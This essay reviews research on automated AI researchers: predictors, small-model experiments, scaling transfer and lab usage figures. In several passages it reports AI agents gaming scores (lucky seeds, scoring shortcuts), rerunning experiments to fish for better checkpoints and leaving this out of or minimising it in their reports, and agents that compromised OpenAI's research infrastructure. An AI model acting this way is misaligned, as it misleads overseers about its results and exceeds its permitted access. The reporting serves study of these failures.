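A small model can reveal bad data in this way, but it is less reliable for predicting how fine-tuning will change a large model's behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that the side effects of fine-tuning can differ even between models of similar size.

Reinforcement learning on pretrained models has probably produced much of the recent progress. Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI had used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If they are right, OpenAI released several generations of flagship models without pretraining a new base model for each.

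Reinforcement learning takes more compute than a tiny pretraining run, even when it starts from a finished model. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the compute used in 2,653 experiments of different kinds. Pretraining a 100-million-parameter model took 18 H100-hours on average. Training a finished 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate another model's mathematics took 37, and reinforcement learning on code with a 7-billion-parameter model took 407. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model would take less compute, but the smaller model can stand in for the larger one only if it sometimes succeeds at the task.

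A lab can test even a new architecture without training a model from scratch. It can take a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), replace some of the layers, and train the result for a while. *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting* (2025) reports that image-generation models redesigned this way almost matched the original's quality, using under 1% of the pretraining compute. *Attention Editing* (2026) applies the idea to language models in two stages. First, each new attention block learns to reproduce the original model's internal signals, and then the whole model learns to match the original's final output. The first stage is necessary because the new blocks start with random weights, and the final output alone gives them too little guidance.

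The changed model gets extra training, so a fair comparison requires training an unchanged copy further from the same checkpoint. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this control for a model with 1.9 billion parameters. The unchanged copy's score on long texts rose at first, then fell back, so extra training alone was unlikely to explain a lasting improvement in the changed model.

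A control doesn't solve every problem with this kind of test. The new layers learn by imitating the old ones, so a good result shows that they can do the same job, but not that they would have learned more if they had been in the model from the start. A branch from a late checkpoint also misses any instability early in training. A small model can stand in for a large one about as well as it does in ordinary architecture research, and a lab could branch from checkpoints of models of several sizes to see whether the effect grows with size.

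### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on how the company's researchers divided their chips between model classes in August 2026. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7, it added further restrictions because of early evidence that Astra, its newest model class, might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers then had to run Astra in higher-security environments.

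Over the following week, the GPU (AI chip) allocation for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation for other model classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages also give a rough idea of Astra's share. If Astra had 100 units of chips before August 7, it lost 59.2, and the other classes gained about 50. Since about 50 units was a 17.2% rise for them, they must have started with about 293. Astra's share of the total therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

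So researchers were already running a substantial share of these experiments on the newest model class. When access narrowed, they moved most of the compute elsewhere. The usual share may have been higher than a quarter, because Astra's allocation had already dropped sharply in July.

The figures don't show that the work moved to small models, because OpenAI doesn't give the sizes of the other classes, which could include the previous flagship. They also don't show that researchers ran equivalent experiments on models in those classes. OpenAI calls the pattern consistent with substitution, but also mentions anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for the chips, which could mean unrelated projects. Some of the August fall may also reflect the end of runs that tested new safeguards, which used most of the Astra allocation between July 20 and August 6.

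### Ranking ideas without running them

An automated researcher can code a new idea in minutes, but running the code may take hours or days. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tried to save some of that time by having a language model choose which ideas to run.

The method builds on AIRA-dojo, an agent that improves a program by trial and error. It takes the best version so far, writes a modified one, runs it and records the score. With a preference model, the agent writes 15 modified versions instead of one. The preference model compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, using the code and the scores of earlier versions. The agent runs only the winner.

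Foster and colleagues tested this on 20 machine-learning tasks. They allowed 24 hours on one chip for each task, with ten repeats. On their scale, 0 is the worst score by any agent and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark came out. The ordinary agent averaged 0.684. It averaged 0.711 with a preference model that only reasoned about the candidates, and 0.729 with a version that first spent up to five minutes running cut-down experiments on them.

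For comparison, the researchers ran all 15 candidates at every step and kept the one with the best validation score, which gave 0.748 without counting the extra compute. Reasoning alone therefore achieved about 42% of the available gain, and reasoning with pilot runs achieved about 70%. Both versions reached the ordinary agent's final score in about 15 hours. On any one task, though, a random run with either preference model had only about a 59% chance of beating a random run without one.

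The pilot runs mattered more in a separate test of 1,000 pairs of candidates. Without pilot runs, three frontier models picked the better candidate between 65% and 67% of the time, and combining their reasoning raised this to 69%. Accuracy was 79% with five minutes of pilot runs and only 84% with four hours. The pilot runs used less training time or part of the data. Using only part of the data made the choices less reliable, and leaving out the learning-rate schedule made them much worse.

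So the best preference model added very small experiments before each larger run rather than replacing small experiments. The two record scores from this work also relied on models that were already trained. For one, the agent fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. For the other, it wrote prompts for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and took a majority vote among ten answers.

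Newer models can judge ideas fairly well even without pilot runs. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight past data-science competitions. Five models then predicted the score after each change. The best predictions, from Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variation and got the direction right for 82% of the changes.

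Every model underestimated large effects. Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 60% of their size. It also missed some surprises completely. In a task on recognising dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) as a change that should make the score worse. Opus 5.5 agreed, and a lab that relied on its prediction would not have run the experiment, but the change improved the score by one standard deviation.

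*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from longer research projects. The models were given the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same project. Using the last score as the prediction gave an error of 0.61 on the paper's scale. Because scores vary randomly between training runs, even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least about 0.21. Current models have closed about half of the gap between those two errors. If the trend continues, future models will close 90% of it by October 2030.

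Predictions can be valuable without being very accurate. Opus 5.5's result corresponds to a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and actual effects. If the hypothetical lab with 9,000 ideas and enough compute for ten frontier runs had a predictor that good, it could rank every idea without training anything and test the top ten at full size. The best of those ten would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average idea, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten ideas picked at random. That is about as good as screening thousands of ideas with small runs whose correlation with full-size results is 0.8. Even with a predictor whose correlation was 0.3, the best of the top ten would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average.

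The correlation would probably be lower than 0.7 if all the ideas were promising. Bansal and colleagues asked for half the changes to make the score worse, and it is easier to tell good ideas from deliberately bad ones than to rank promising ones. Their experiments also finished within 15 minutes and didn't involve training large language models. They conclude that predictions can help agents decide what to run first but can't yet replace the runs.

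### Learning from earlier experiments

A model predicts the result of an experiment much better if it is given the results of similar experiments. In robotics and games, a world model predicts what will happen if an agent takes a certain action. Wang and colleagues use the term for a model that predicts how much a change to how a model is trained or run will help. Their research world model is an ordinary language model, by default Claude Opus 5, that reads a description of the experiment and, if available, records of earlier ones.

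The score measures how well the predicted ranking of changes matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Over five kinds of experiment, the average score was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same kind of experiment. Records from other setups also helped. When the model ranked changes to one pretraining setup using only results from four others, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

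Better rankings led to better choices. When the model could pick three of 16 changes to run, the gain it lost by missing the best one was 58% smaller with records from the same setting. In a longer test with 24 runs over eight rounds, those records increased the final improvement by about 16%.

Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models in one of the pretraining setups, and the weakest one with the records ranked changes better than the strongest one without them. Increasing Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

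All the pretraining records came from models with 100 million to 190 million parameters. So the experiments show that knowledge carries over between training recipes, but they hardly test whether it carries over to larger models.

Records can also mislead when the starting point changes. The Nanochat setup already used the Muon training algorithm. A simple statistical method predicted that a Muon change would improve its result by 0.018, because similar changes had helped in other setups, but the change made the result 0.036 worse. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted that it would be 0.035 worse.

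A lab can also start a run and predict how it will end. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and showed language models the first 20% of each, along with its settings and code. They scored the forecasts on a scale where repeating the last known value earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 1. On pretraining and fine-tuning losses, the best language model scored 0.66, slightly above the best curve-fitting method at 0.62. On the noisier rewards from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 for the language model and 0.13 for curve fitting. Showing the language models related runs cut their error on loss curves by 39%.

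Knowing what was in the code helped most when the curve couldn't show its effect. In one test, a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of the run. Two language models read a description of the change and correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs. Assuming that the current leader would stay ahead was right only 46% of the time.

If a lab trusted such forecasts, it could start five full-size runs with the compute needed to complete one, which would make direct experiments at frontier scale more attractive. But none of the methods reliably predicted which runs would fail later, and the best language model's score fell to 0.31 on runs with sparse records.

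### Training predictors on small runs

Training an automated researcher with reinforcement learning is slow because the agent writes many solutions to each problem, and the computer has to run every one to find out how good it is. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) replaced most of these runs with predictions from a language model, a method they call world-model reinforcement learning.

A predicted score can be noisy, and it can also be biased, for example if the predictor consistently overrates complicated solutions. Yang and colleagues prove an error bound in which the bias term doesn't shrink with more training, because the agent keeps optimizing for the predicted scores. They therefore ran about 10% of the groups of solutions and used the results to correct the predicted scores, giving the real results more weight when the predictor was less accurate.

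The table shows the results for an agent with 9 billion parameters. The score is the agent's average percentile among people who entered the same data-science competitions.

| Source of rewards | GPU-hours | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions, with about 10% real runs | 349 | 21.6 |

Training on predictions alone saved a lot of compute but produced a worse agent. With a small share of real runs and the corrections, the agent beat the one trained only on real runs. The corrections were essential, because mixing real and predicted scores without them gave 16.8.

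The predictors so far are mostly used on experiments of the same size as those they learned from. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent to use small runs to configure larger ones. They gathered results from over a million GPU-hours of earlier experiments into a table, where the agent could look them up in seconds. The experiments covered choices of network shape, pretraining hyperparameters, reinforcement learning settings and training data mix.

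They sorted the experiments into small, medium and large. During training, they gave the agent the best configurations from the small runs, and it had to find good ones for medium runs. In the final test, they gave it the medium results, and it had to configure large runs in at most five tries. This meant going from models with up to 3 billion parameters, or runs on up to 10 billion tokens, to models with 7 billion parameters or runs on 20 billion tokens. The aim was to teach the agent how the best configuration changes with scale, so that it wouldn't just copy the best one from the smaller runs.

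Guo and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the agent's best configuration and the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had an average regret of 0.247 before training. Learning from examples of successful searches reduced it to 0.144, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 0.035.

In one test, the agent had to choose a learning rate for a 536-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens of text. The untrained agent chose 0.0055, the highest rate available. The trained agent had learned that larger models need lower rates and chose 0.00195, which gave a slightly better result. But it had also learned that more text allows a slightly higher rate, while Zhou and colleagues found the opposite. The agent's rule may hold only for the kind of runs it learned from.

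The researchers also tested what happens when small runs are misleading. For reinforcement-learning settings, they trained the agent only on experiments whose best setting was the worst one in the final test. The agent did worse, but not as badly as an older method, whose regret reached about 0.43. The agent recovered once they added more representative experiments, and its regret was about 0.02 with the full set.

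The largest runs in this work were tiny by frontier standards. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/600,000 of the compute for Grok 4. That is only about five times the compute for a 3-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, so the agent didn't have to extrapolate very far.

### Whether predictors can do without small runs

For now, predictors depend on real experiments, and most of those are small. The best preference model ran its own pilot experiments, the research world model needed records of experiments, and world-model reinforcement learning went wrong without real runs. Even a predictor that needs no records to make a prediction may have been trained on them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), for example, describes training 8-billion-parameter models on pairs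 of research ideas with known results.

But a lab may not need many new runs. The 2,653 experiments that Wang and colleagues used took about 172,000 H100-hours, a twentieth of what one training run with 1% of Grok 4's compute would take. A large lab may already have a much bigger archive of past runs. For routine questions, such as which learning rate to use with a familiar design, predictions from old runs could replace most new small ones. Guo and colleagues estimate that, over 30 configuration tasks, their agent would use 3.6 times less compute than methods that start each task from nothing, even counting the small runs it learned from.

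The Nanochat example shows that the archive becomes less useful as the lab's models change. It is least useful for a new capability mechanism, because it contains no similar experiments to learn from. A sensible lab would therefore save its small runs for unfamiliar ideas, and this would suit safety researchers, who most need early versions of those ideas. An agent that runs whatever has the highest predicted gain might instead use its small runs on familiar ideas. If its predictor underestimates large effects, the agent could rate an unusual idea as mediocre and never test it at any size.

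A predictor also can't learn from small runs about improvements that appear only in large models. A lab could get around this by having the predictor learn from experiments on the lab's finished frontier models. Wang and colleagues' results for reinforcement learning suggest that it might not need many experiments. With records of 34 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the match between predicted and real rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.62. On a model the size of K3, 34 runs like the invented one in the cost table would take about 100,000 chip-hours, less than a third of the chip-hours needed for a single run at a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The lab could then choose its next experiments on the large model without training a small one.

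## What automated research systems do now

Most automated researchers with published results run their experiments on models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. People chose those sizes before the agents started work. The results are good evidence that agents can do useful research on small models, but weak evidence that agents would choose to start with them.

Some of these systems work on pretraining. The best known is autoresearch, by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Its agent edits a training script, trains a small language model for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the score improves (Schmid, 2026, *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*). *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system that turns language models' ideas into code and runs the experiments in parallel. One of its two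 tasks comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The AI company Prime Intellect also ran agents on a version of the speedrun and published the logs of about 10,000 runs.

Other systems work on post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent an untuned model and ten hours on one H100 to raise the model's score on a test. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents 104 hours to turn an untuned model into a general assistant. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, at Anthropic) had nine agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements.

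| System | Models trained | Scale of the work | Who chose the size | Models used to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | 12 layers | About 700 short runs | Karpathy | 24 layers |
| Si and colleagues, pretraining | 124 million parameters | 25 minutes per run | Taken from the speedrun | Same size |
| Si and colleagues, post-training | 1.5 billion | Fixed time per run | The researchers | Same size |
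| Prime Intellect | 124 million | About 10,000 runs | The speedrun's rules | Same size |
| PostTrainBench | 1.7 to 4 billion | 10 hours on one chip | The researchers | Same models |
| Athanor | 4 billion | 104 hours on 32 chips | The researchers | Same model |
| Weak-to-strong study | 0.5 and 4 billion | 800 agent-hours | The researchers | Same models, then Claude Sonnet 4 |

All of this work uses very little compute by frontier standards. A five-minute run on one H100 at 40% of peak speed uses about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, or one four-billionth of the compute for Grok 4. All 500 jobs in the Athanor campaign took a total of 3,086 chip-hours. If the chips were H100s, that is about 1/110,000 of the Grok 4 run, and a university group with a hundred chips could repeat it.

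The researchers had practical reasons to choose small models. Wen and colleagues wanted a clear gap between the weak model and the strong one, a weak model that did better than chance, and fine-tuning runs that finished in under two hours. Si and colleagues wanted open-ended problems with well-established baselines. METR (2026) recommends contests like the speedrun for measuring agents because many people have already competed in them, and their records give a rough idea of how much human effort each gain took. A lab trying to improve its flagship model would also care about speed, but much less about having human records for comparison.

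### Gains that someone tried on a larger model

Karpathy ran autoresearch on nanochat, his code for training a model about as good as GPT-2. Over two days, the agent ran about 700 experiments on 12-layer models and found about 20 improvements. According to Schmid, all of them also worked on 24-layer models, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Karpathy had already tuned this code carefully, but several of the improvements fixed things he had missed. He had normalised the quantities used to compute the attention scores but left out a multiplier, which made attention too diffuse. He also hadn't regularised one set of embeddings. Corrections like these have a good chance of helping at any model size, so it isn't very surprising that they carried over.

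People had already made testing at a second size a requirement of the project. According to its documentation on Mintlify, nanochat is meant to train a whole series of models, so an improvement must work at different depths.

The range of model sizes is narrow, though. The documentation lists a 24-layer baseline from January 2026 that took 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the compute for Grok 4. Nanochat normally makes a model wider as it gets deeper, so doubling the depth gives roughly eight times as many parameters in the layers. This increase is within the tenfold range over which Lourie and colleagues found extrapolation workable.

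A five-minute limit can also favour changes that wouldn't help a longer run. Garry's List, a blog, describes another autoresearch session, in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. One change halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update, so that more updates fit into the time. Another shortened some of the model's attention windows to 256 tokens. Both are sensible for a tiny model with almost no time to train, but a run that lasts weeks has plenty of updates, and a more capable model may make more use of distant text.

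Findings from small models don't always have to transfer to larger ones. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used the same method overnight on a model that expands search queries. After 37 experiments, his 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 19% higher than his previous 1.6-billion-parameter one. He wanted a small model, so the experiments were already at full size. Frontier labs want large models, and Karpathy expects them to have a swarm of agents tune small models together and then move the best ideas up to larger and larger ones, with people helping only if they want to (Fortune, 2026). He calls the remaining work "just engineering", although he accepts that it will be a lot more complex at a frontier lab than in the 630 lines of code his agent edited.

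Si and colleagues' post-training result is a good example of a gain that needs a larger test. Their search raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course given the same assignment. The winning method removed two parts of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and then tuned the settings precisely. One of the removed parts was clipping, which limits how much the model learns from any one answer once the model has already changed a lot. Si and colleagues say only that the simpler version did better in this setup. A limit like this might be unnecessary in a short run on a small model but essential in a long run on a large one, and a score at 1.5 billion parameters isn't enough to tell whether that is so.

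Their pretraining result was less impressive next to human work. The search cut the time to reach the target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human entry in the speedrun took 2.1 minutes. However, the search ran for ten rounds, and the speedrun community had been improving the same program for much longer.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

Anthropic ran the most informative test of whether agents' discoveries carry over to larger models. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them on judgements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers study this problem by having a weak model label examples, with some mistakes, and training a strong model on those labels. They then measure how close the strong model gets to the result it would have reached with correct labels.

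The measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

In an invented example, the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model trained on correct labels scores 80%. A method with a PGR of 0.23 gets the strong model to 64.6%, and one with a PGR of 0.97 gets it to 79.4%.

The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. The weak model was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best had a PGR of 0.23.

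Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem for five days, a total of 800 hours across the agents. Each had its own isolated computer, a forum for sharing findings, and a common store of code. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' computers, so the agents had to send their predictions to a server, which returned a score. The agents could plan their experiments however they liked. Their best method had a PGR of 0.97, and the effort cost about $18,000 in compute and model use.

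The two figures don't fairly compare people with agents, because the researchers were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. People also helped the agents by giving each a different starting research direction. When Wen and colleagues didn't assign these directions, the agents converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score.

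The agents could also submit as many predictions as they wanted, which encouraged them to exploit the scoring. Some picked random seeds that happened to score well. On a mathematics version of the task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. On a coding version, they worked out which language model had written each solution, because some models were right more often. Wen and colleagues chose the chat task for the main search because it was harder to cheat on.

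They then tried two methods from the chat task on mathematics and coding, changing the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method worked on both. The second worked on mathematics but not on coding, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse for code. All these tests used the same small models.

For the test on a production model, they chose a method that had scored 0.78. It works in several steps:

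1. Before any training, the strong model sees each pair of answers several times, with different wording and in both orders. The difference between the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" measures how strongly it prefers one answer.
2. A statistical model uses these preferences to estimate when the weak teacher's label is likely to be wrong.
3. The method combines the label and the preferences into a corrected label.
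4. The strong model trains on the corrected labels. Its new predictions then improve the estimate of the teacher's mistakes, and the cycle runs a second time.

Wen and colleagues applied this to Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a different set of human preferences between chat answers. Their best version raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the first step. On the production data, the base model's preferences between A and B were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked the model in the wrong way, since they tried only a forced choice with a one-token answer. They didn't try letting the model reason before it chose, or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each full answer. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the data and models on which the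 agents found them.

Anthropic lists the failed transfer among the study's caveats, along with people having chosen the problem and created the scoring rubric. But the transfer was only one test of one method, and it changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it doesn't show that size caused the failure. Wen and colleagues don't attribute the failure mainly to size.

Their explanation suggests a way to check, before training a large model for the task, whether the method is likely to work on it. The preferences in the first step come from the model as it was before that training, so a lab could measure them with a small amount of inference. If they were weak, the method would probably fail. An automated researcher that recorded what each of its discoveries relied on could run this kind of check on every idea before moving it to a larger model.

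Anthropic has since used agents on other safety problems, again with small models. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that agents had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is encouraging for safety research because small models are the ones outsiders can use. After the Sonnet 4 result, though, it would be unwise to assume that these fixes work on a frontier model without testing them there.

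### How much the agents discover

Agents do best when they can combine known methods and try many settings. Athanor is the strongest public example. In the final measurement, its agents had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3. The version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions scored 66.5. On a second set of tests that the agents didn't know about, their model scored 48.2 and the developers' version 47.9. The developers' two reasoning models of the same size scored higher on both sets.

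Every main stage of the agents' recipe was a known method. They fine-tuned the model on public examples of reasoning, used reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of several trained models, and then trained the result on its own best answers. Their contribution was to combine these stages and fix the problems that came up. For example, one agent noticed that its model sometimes got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next token, as it did in most of the tests. These loops were rare in training, where the model chose tokens partly at random. The agent had the model always choose the most likely token in a quarter of its training attempts, so that reinforcement learning could penalize the loops. With that change and a new set of training problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

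This is much better than the results of *PostTrainBench* in March 2026, where the best agent averaged 23.2% and the developers' tuned models 51.1%. The gap is partly due to newer agents, but *PostTrainBench* also gave each agent only ten chip-hours and no starter code, while the Athanor team had about 3,000 chip-hours and software that ran its experiments. The older agents could already beat the developers' models on a narrow target. One raised a Gemma model's score for calling software functions to 89%, against 67% for Google's own version, which also had to be good at many other things.

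The agents have had more trouble inventing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test called InnovationEval, in which an agent must match a recent human discovery without having seen the paper. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find an equally good method.

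Sol achieved at most 35% of SDPO's gain, mostly by reusing older methods. Its version also trained much more slowly, and after allowing for that, the gain was 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report, while Sol left them out.

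Running experiments until one gives a lucky result is easiest when each run takes little compute, so it is a particular danger in small-scale research. Agents don't always do it. The Athanor agents realised that their best scores were probably too high and tested 23 of their best models again. They may have done this partly because they knew that the final score would come from repeated measurements. For 19 of the models, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

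Owen and Bye also tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several experiments went badly.

Fable 5.1's failure shows how an automated scale ladder could go wrong. The method worked for its inventors, so the problem was probably in the agent's code or settings. If the agent had been running a scale ladder, it would have rejected a good idea at the first step, for reasons unrelated to model size. If this happens often, the agent will wrongly conclude from its own poor experiments that small experiments are uninformative.

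Other studies found a similar shortage of new ideas. Prime Intellect's agents were very good at searching through settings and combining methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could spend hours on the same few settings. Of the three models Si and colleagues used in their evolutionary search, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on. When they used reinforcement learning to train another model to propose ideas, its average idea improved but its best didn't, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement.

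Running more agents doesn't necessarily add variety. All four Athanor agents chose the same public dataset within the first hour, and it supplied at least three-quarters of the public data in each of their first mixtures. They never compared two sources of data with everything else held fixed. A lab with thousands of copies of one agent could have the same problem, and its 9,000 ideas might be minor variations on a few dozen.

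These strengths and weaknesses favour small experiments for now, because such thorough tuning would take too much compute on larger models. An agent with a few original ideas would have more reason to test them in a large run.

### When agents choose the size of a run

No public study seems to have let agents choose freely between small experiments and runs near the frontier, though some have offered a smaller version of that choice. The best evidence that agents would use small runs without being told to comes from Meng and colleagues, whose agents mostly chose small experiments. But those agents had been told that their spending would be reported, and their task was to predict the results of larger runs, not to build a better model.

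One agent in *PostTrainBench* started with a large training run instead of a small test. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve a Gemma model at programming, and it first trained the model on 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the run was 38% complete, with an estimated nine hours remaining. It timed out with less than four hours left in the test. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and later used 30,000, which raised the model's score from 0% to 37.3%.

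A trial of a few minutes would have shown that the first run couldn't finish. The agent learned to work at a smaller scale only after losing more than half its time. A single run by a model from 2025 is weak evidence about agents in general, but it shows that an agent under a tight limit won't necessarily begin with a small test.

The Athanor agents used both short and long runs. They couldn't change the size of the model, but they could choose how much data to use and how long to train. Within an hour, each had collected 300,000 to 600,000 training examples. Each agent's first full fine-tuning run took 4.4 to 8.5 hours, although most of the team's fine-tuning jobs were short. A typical reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours.

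Runs in the speedrun can be compared by their loss. Zhou, Wang and colleagues argue that post-training has no such common measure because each stage minimises something different, so the only way to evaluate a recipe is to train the model and test it. Agents working on a large model may therefore favour full-size runs, unless they can show that a smaller model responds to a recipe in the same way.

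The campaign's early gains, however, cost much less than its later ones. The agents reached a score of about 50 after spending $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400. The remaining six points or so cost about $8,000. Agents with a fixed budget might do best to use a small model for the early, easy gains and save the large one for the end.

In autoresearch, the agent can change the model's size. In the session with 83 experiments, it kept a nine-layer model with an unchanged width. But Karpathy had already set the compute for each experiment by limiting every run to five minutes. A larger model processes less text in that time, so the agent was choosing the best size for a five-minute run.

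Agents with more freedom don't always manage their resources well. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of compute and the central questions from two unpublished papers. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering without help but made no real progress on the questions. Kirgis and colleagues blamed several faults, including little awareness of resources and difficulty abandoning approaches that weren't working. An agent with those faults could waste a frontier-scale run as easily as a small one, at far greater cost to the lab.

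A new benchmark comes closer to the choice a lab faces. In September 2026, OpenRSI, a research group with university and company partners, published a preview of a task called Marin-Scaling-Ladder. An agent has to design a better optimizer, the algorithm that updates a model's weights, and show that it works at six model sizes between 550 million and 2.5 billion parameters. Training once at every size takes about 3,600 GPU-hours. The largest model accounts for 82% of that, while the three smallest together take only 76 GPU-hours.

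OpenRSI lists 18,432 H100-hours for each run of the task, which would cover about five complete ladders, or 240 passes through the three smallest sizes. If the rules let an agent divide that time as it likes, a record of how it did so would be direct evidence of whether it chooses to test ideas on small models first. But the designers made results at every size count towards the score, which gives the agent a strong reason to use the smaller models too. A cleaner experiment would score only the largest model, count the compute agents use against them, and let them decide whether to train the smaller ones.

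Most public systems use small models because their makers had limited money and wanted quick results. A frontier lab has more money, but it also has to divide its compute among many agents. Public results show that agents can already do research on small models, so it is plausible that a lab would tell its agents to start there. But we can't tell from these results what agents would do with a large budget and an instruction to improve the best model as fast as possible.

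### Figures from inside the labs

Frontier labs use agents much more heavily than any of these studies did, but they publish mostly totals. By mid-August 2026, agents across OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, their total runtime was still below total human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) suggests that a few people have become comfortable running many agents at once while most use them sparingly.

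Runtime is a poor measure of work. The Athanor agents spent 87% of their sessions waiting for jobs to finish and were active for only about 9%. If OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays includes waiting, it could represent much less than 3.1 days of activity. But an agent can write code far faster than a person, so an hour of its activity may produce more than an hour of a person's.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI links the rise to greater use of its coding agent, but notes that its compute also grew significantly over the same period. If the number of experiments grew faster than total compute, either the average experiment became smaller or researchers moved compute from other work. If compute grew faster, experiments may have become larger.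 The count therefore doesn't show whether agents have made small runs more or less common.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning remains a tiny part of what the agents write, although they do more of every kind of research work than they did in January. Agents also still need help with longer tasks. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

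Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between running experiments and choosing them, but the gap is closing. With each new model, the company repeats a test in which Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is the clearest case of an AI system far outperforming people at small-scale research, though Anthropic set the goal and the measure in advance.

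Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another model, given the outcome of the session, compared this proposal with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed the better step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor. Deciding whether to try an idea on a larger model takes the same kind of judgement, but with much more compute at stake.

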